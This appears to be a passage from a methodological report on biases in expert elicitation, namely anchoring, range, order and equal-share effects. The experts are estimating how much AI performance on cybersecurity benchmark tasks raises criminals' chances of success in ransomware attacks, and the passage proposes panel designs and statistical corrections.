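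Difficulty may be like the number of programs, which is hard to judge without a comparison. An expert looking at one task can see how closely it resembles a real attack, but needs other tasks to judge whether two hours is a long solve time. So experts should give more weight to resemblance when they see tasks one at a time, and more to difficulty when they see them together. The pilot fits this prediction. Expert 3 lowered the estimate for Unbreakable, a harder task than the one before, after noting that its direct usefulness to an attacker was probably limited. The totals from the ransomware experts, who had all five tasks in front of them, rose steadily with difficulty. But the pilot was not a pure case of separate judgement, because people who judge items in turn may remember the earlier ones and compare, as Hsee and colleagues point out.

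Neither format is clearly better. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that the experiments do not show whether judging options together or separately is reliable. A steep curve from experts who saw all the tasks could mean that the comparison helped them understand the difficulty or made them exaggerate it.

### Estimates held near a stated baseline

In the best-known experiment on anchoring bias, from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, having rigged it to stop at 10 or 65. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. A 55-point difference in an irrelevant number therefore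 shifted the median estimate by 20 points, or about 36% of the difference.

If an expert adjusts too little from a stated baseline, the answer is

baseline + a × (belief − baseline), with a below 1.

Staying near the baseline should shrink every reported uplift by the same proportion. The wheel experiment suggests a = 0.64, so an expert who believes that a system raises the criminals' chance of success from 25% to 60% would report 47%. This error is hard to notice because the curve keeps its shape, whereas pulling towards equal shares would distort the spacing between anchors. But a baseline is real information, unlike a number from a wheel, so staying near it is partly sensible, and a could be quite different for a panel of specialists.

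Murray and colleagues told every expert in the pilot that the baseline was 25%, so there is no comparison group that didn't see it. All seven final answers for It Has Begun were between 25.5% and 30%. Anchoring bias would produce that result, but so would believing, as expert 4 wrote, that the criminals already had the skills the task required. For Frog WAF, group A's answer was more than 40 points above the baseline, so any anchoring in that group was not very strong. Group B's was 13 points above, and it is impossible to tell how much of its caution came from seeing the baseline.

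Splitting one panel in two would be enough for a test. Half of the experts would get the baseline at the start, and the other half would see it after giving their first estimates but before the discussion. Delaying the baseline would follow Hemming and colleagues' advice to hold back data until after the first round, and the second-round answers would still take it into account. But experts without the baseline have to estimate both it and the uplift, so their first estimates would probably differ more.

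### Changing the order and splitting the anchors

Some of the pilot's participants felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task. The simplest remedy is to ask about the tasks in random order, but this only partly corrects the bias. Suppose every expert, out of habit, adds two more points with each question after the first. If experts see five tasks in order of difficulty, the easiest gets no extra points and the hardest gets eight, so the rise between them is eight points too large. If the order is random, every task gets four extra points on average. The slope is then right on average, but the whole curve is four points too high and individual answers vary more.

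Five tasks can be put in 120 orders, but five orders are enough for each task to appear once in each position. With ten experts, two could use each order. The organisers would still have to explain the scale first, because an expert who begins with the hardest task has nothing to compare it with.

Giving each expert only one anchor goes further, since nobody can then build a series. The risk, as the exam experiment shows, is that people without a sense of the scale give nearly the same answer everywhere. Telling them the range should help. In another experiment that Hsee and colleagues describe, 202 students named prices for one or both of two CD players, and which player got the higher price depended on whether students saw one or both. This reversal disappeared when the students learned the range of a technical measure of sound quality.

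The bigger obstacle is the number of experts needed. The pilot's final answers for Frog WAF had a standard deviation of 18.6 points. To estimate the mean answer with a standard error of three points, an elicitor would need (18.6/3)², or about 38 experts, for that one anchor. Most of this variation is disagreement between people that applies to several tasks, so giving each person only one task is inefficient.

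A compromise is to give each expert three of the five anchors. There are ten possible sets of three, so ten experts cover them all, and six of them judge each task. For the ransomware model, this would cut the number of estimates per round from 50 to 30. It also allows a check for range effects. Of the six experts who judge the fourth task, only three also see the fifth, which is harder. If the other three give higher estimates for the fourth task, the set of tasks they see is influencing their answers. With three people in each group, only a large difference would be visible.

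### Holding back one anchor

An elicitor can also leave out the answer for one anchor when drawing the curve and see how close the curve comes to it. This check is possible for the pilot's three middle tasks. The table shows the five experts' average answer for each task, in percent, and the estimate from a straight line between the neighbouring tasks on each of the three scales used earlier.

| Task held back | Experts | Line in minutes | Line in logarithm of time | Line in ranking places |
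|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Tools | 36.0 | 29.5 | 32.3 | 30.5 |
| Unbreakable | 35.4 | 40.9 | 43.5 | 45.0 |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 48.2 | 48.7 | 51.2 | 54.4 |

The average error is about four percentage points when interpolating in minutes, five on the logarithmic scale and seven in ranking places. The ranking was the worst of the three scales for these experts, even though the placement of real systems on the Cybench anchors would suggest using it. Holding back Frog WAF tests extrapolation rather than interpolation. A line through the two tasks before it gives 57% in minutes and 51% in ranking places, compared with the experts' average of 58%.

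The test measures only whether the curve agrees with the experts, who could be wrong. Experts who raise each answer by a steady amount out of habit would pass it easily. The test is more informative if the held-back question goes to people who haven't seen the other anchors, or to the same experts weeks later, when they no longer remember their earlier answers.

### Asking for the score or for the jump

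Experts can also answer the reversed question, borrowed from drug trials, by picking from a list the task a system would have to solve before the criminals had a 50% chance of success. Researchers can then check the two answers for consistency, as in the interviews about the Atlantic circulation. An expert who gave 38% for Frog WAF should name a harder task for 50%.

None of the experiments above asked people to choose a task from a list, but they give some reason to expect that the range of tasks listed would still bias the answers. An unsure expert may choose a task near the middle of the list, and would then choose a harder one if the list ran up to 24-hour tasks than if it stopped at five and a half hours. Giving two panels lists that end at different task lengths would test this.

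Asking experts where a jump lies is the most direct way to find out what happens between two anchors. The obvious format is to have them divide 100% among the intervals, including one below the easiest anchor and one above the hardest. Fox and Clemen found that answers in this format drift towards equal shares. With five anchors there are six intervals, so equal shares would be about 17% each.

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, look for a way to reduce the bias. They treat a reported probability as a blend of the person's real belief and a prior belief that all the cases are equally likely. For a yes-or-no question, the equal share is one half, so

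reported = λ × belief + (1 − λ)/2.

Suppose an elicitor divides the scale into three intervals and asks separately how likely the jump is to lie in each one. The expert answers 50%, 38% and 32%, which add up to 120%. The elicitor can use the excess to calculate λ. Because the three beliefs must add up to 100%, the reports should add up to λ + 3(1 − λ)/2, which equals 120% when λ is 0.6. The beliefs are then (reported − 0.2)/0.6, which gives 50%, 30% and 20%. Scaling the answers down to 100% would instead give 42%, 32% and 27%, and would leave much of the pull towards equal shares in place.

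Suleymanov provides some support for corrections of this kind, using a slightly different formula. He took data from an experiment with coin flips, where the true probabilities are known, and calculated people's underlying beliefs from their answers to yes-or-no questions. Those beliefs predicted the answers to the other questions better than the true probabilities did. But a single λ for all questions sometimes fitted badly, and for some ways of dividing the outcomes it did worse than assuming no bias. He suggests that people are surer about some divisions than others. For a benchmark, that would mean a weaker correction at scores where the experts know existing systems well and a stronger one at scores where they have to imagine the systems.

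Asking three more questions about each of the ten factors in the ransomware model would add 30 questions to the 50 each expert already answers in a round. An elicitor would probably ask them only about the one or two attack steps where the first answers jump from one benchmark score to the next.
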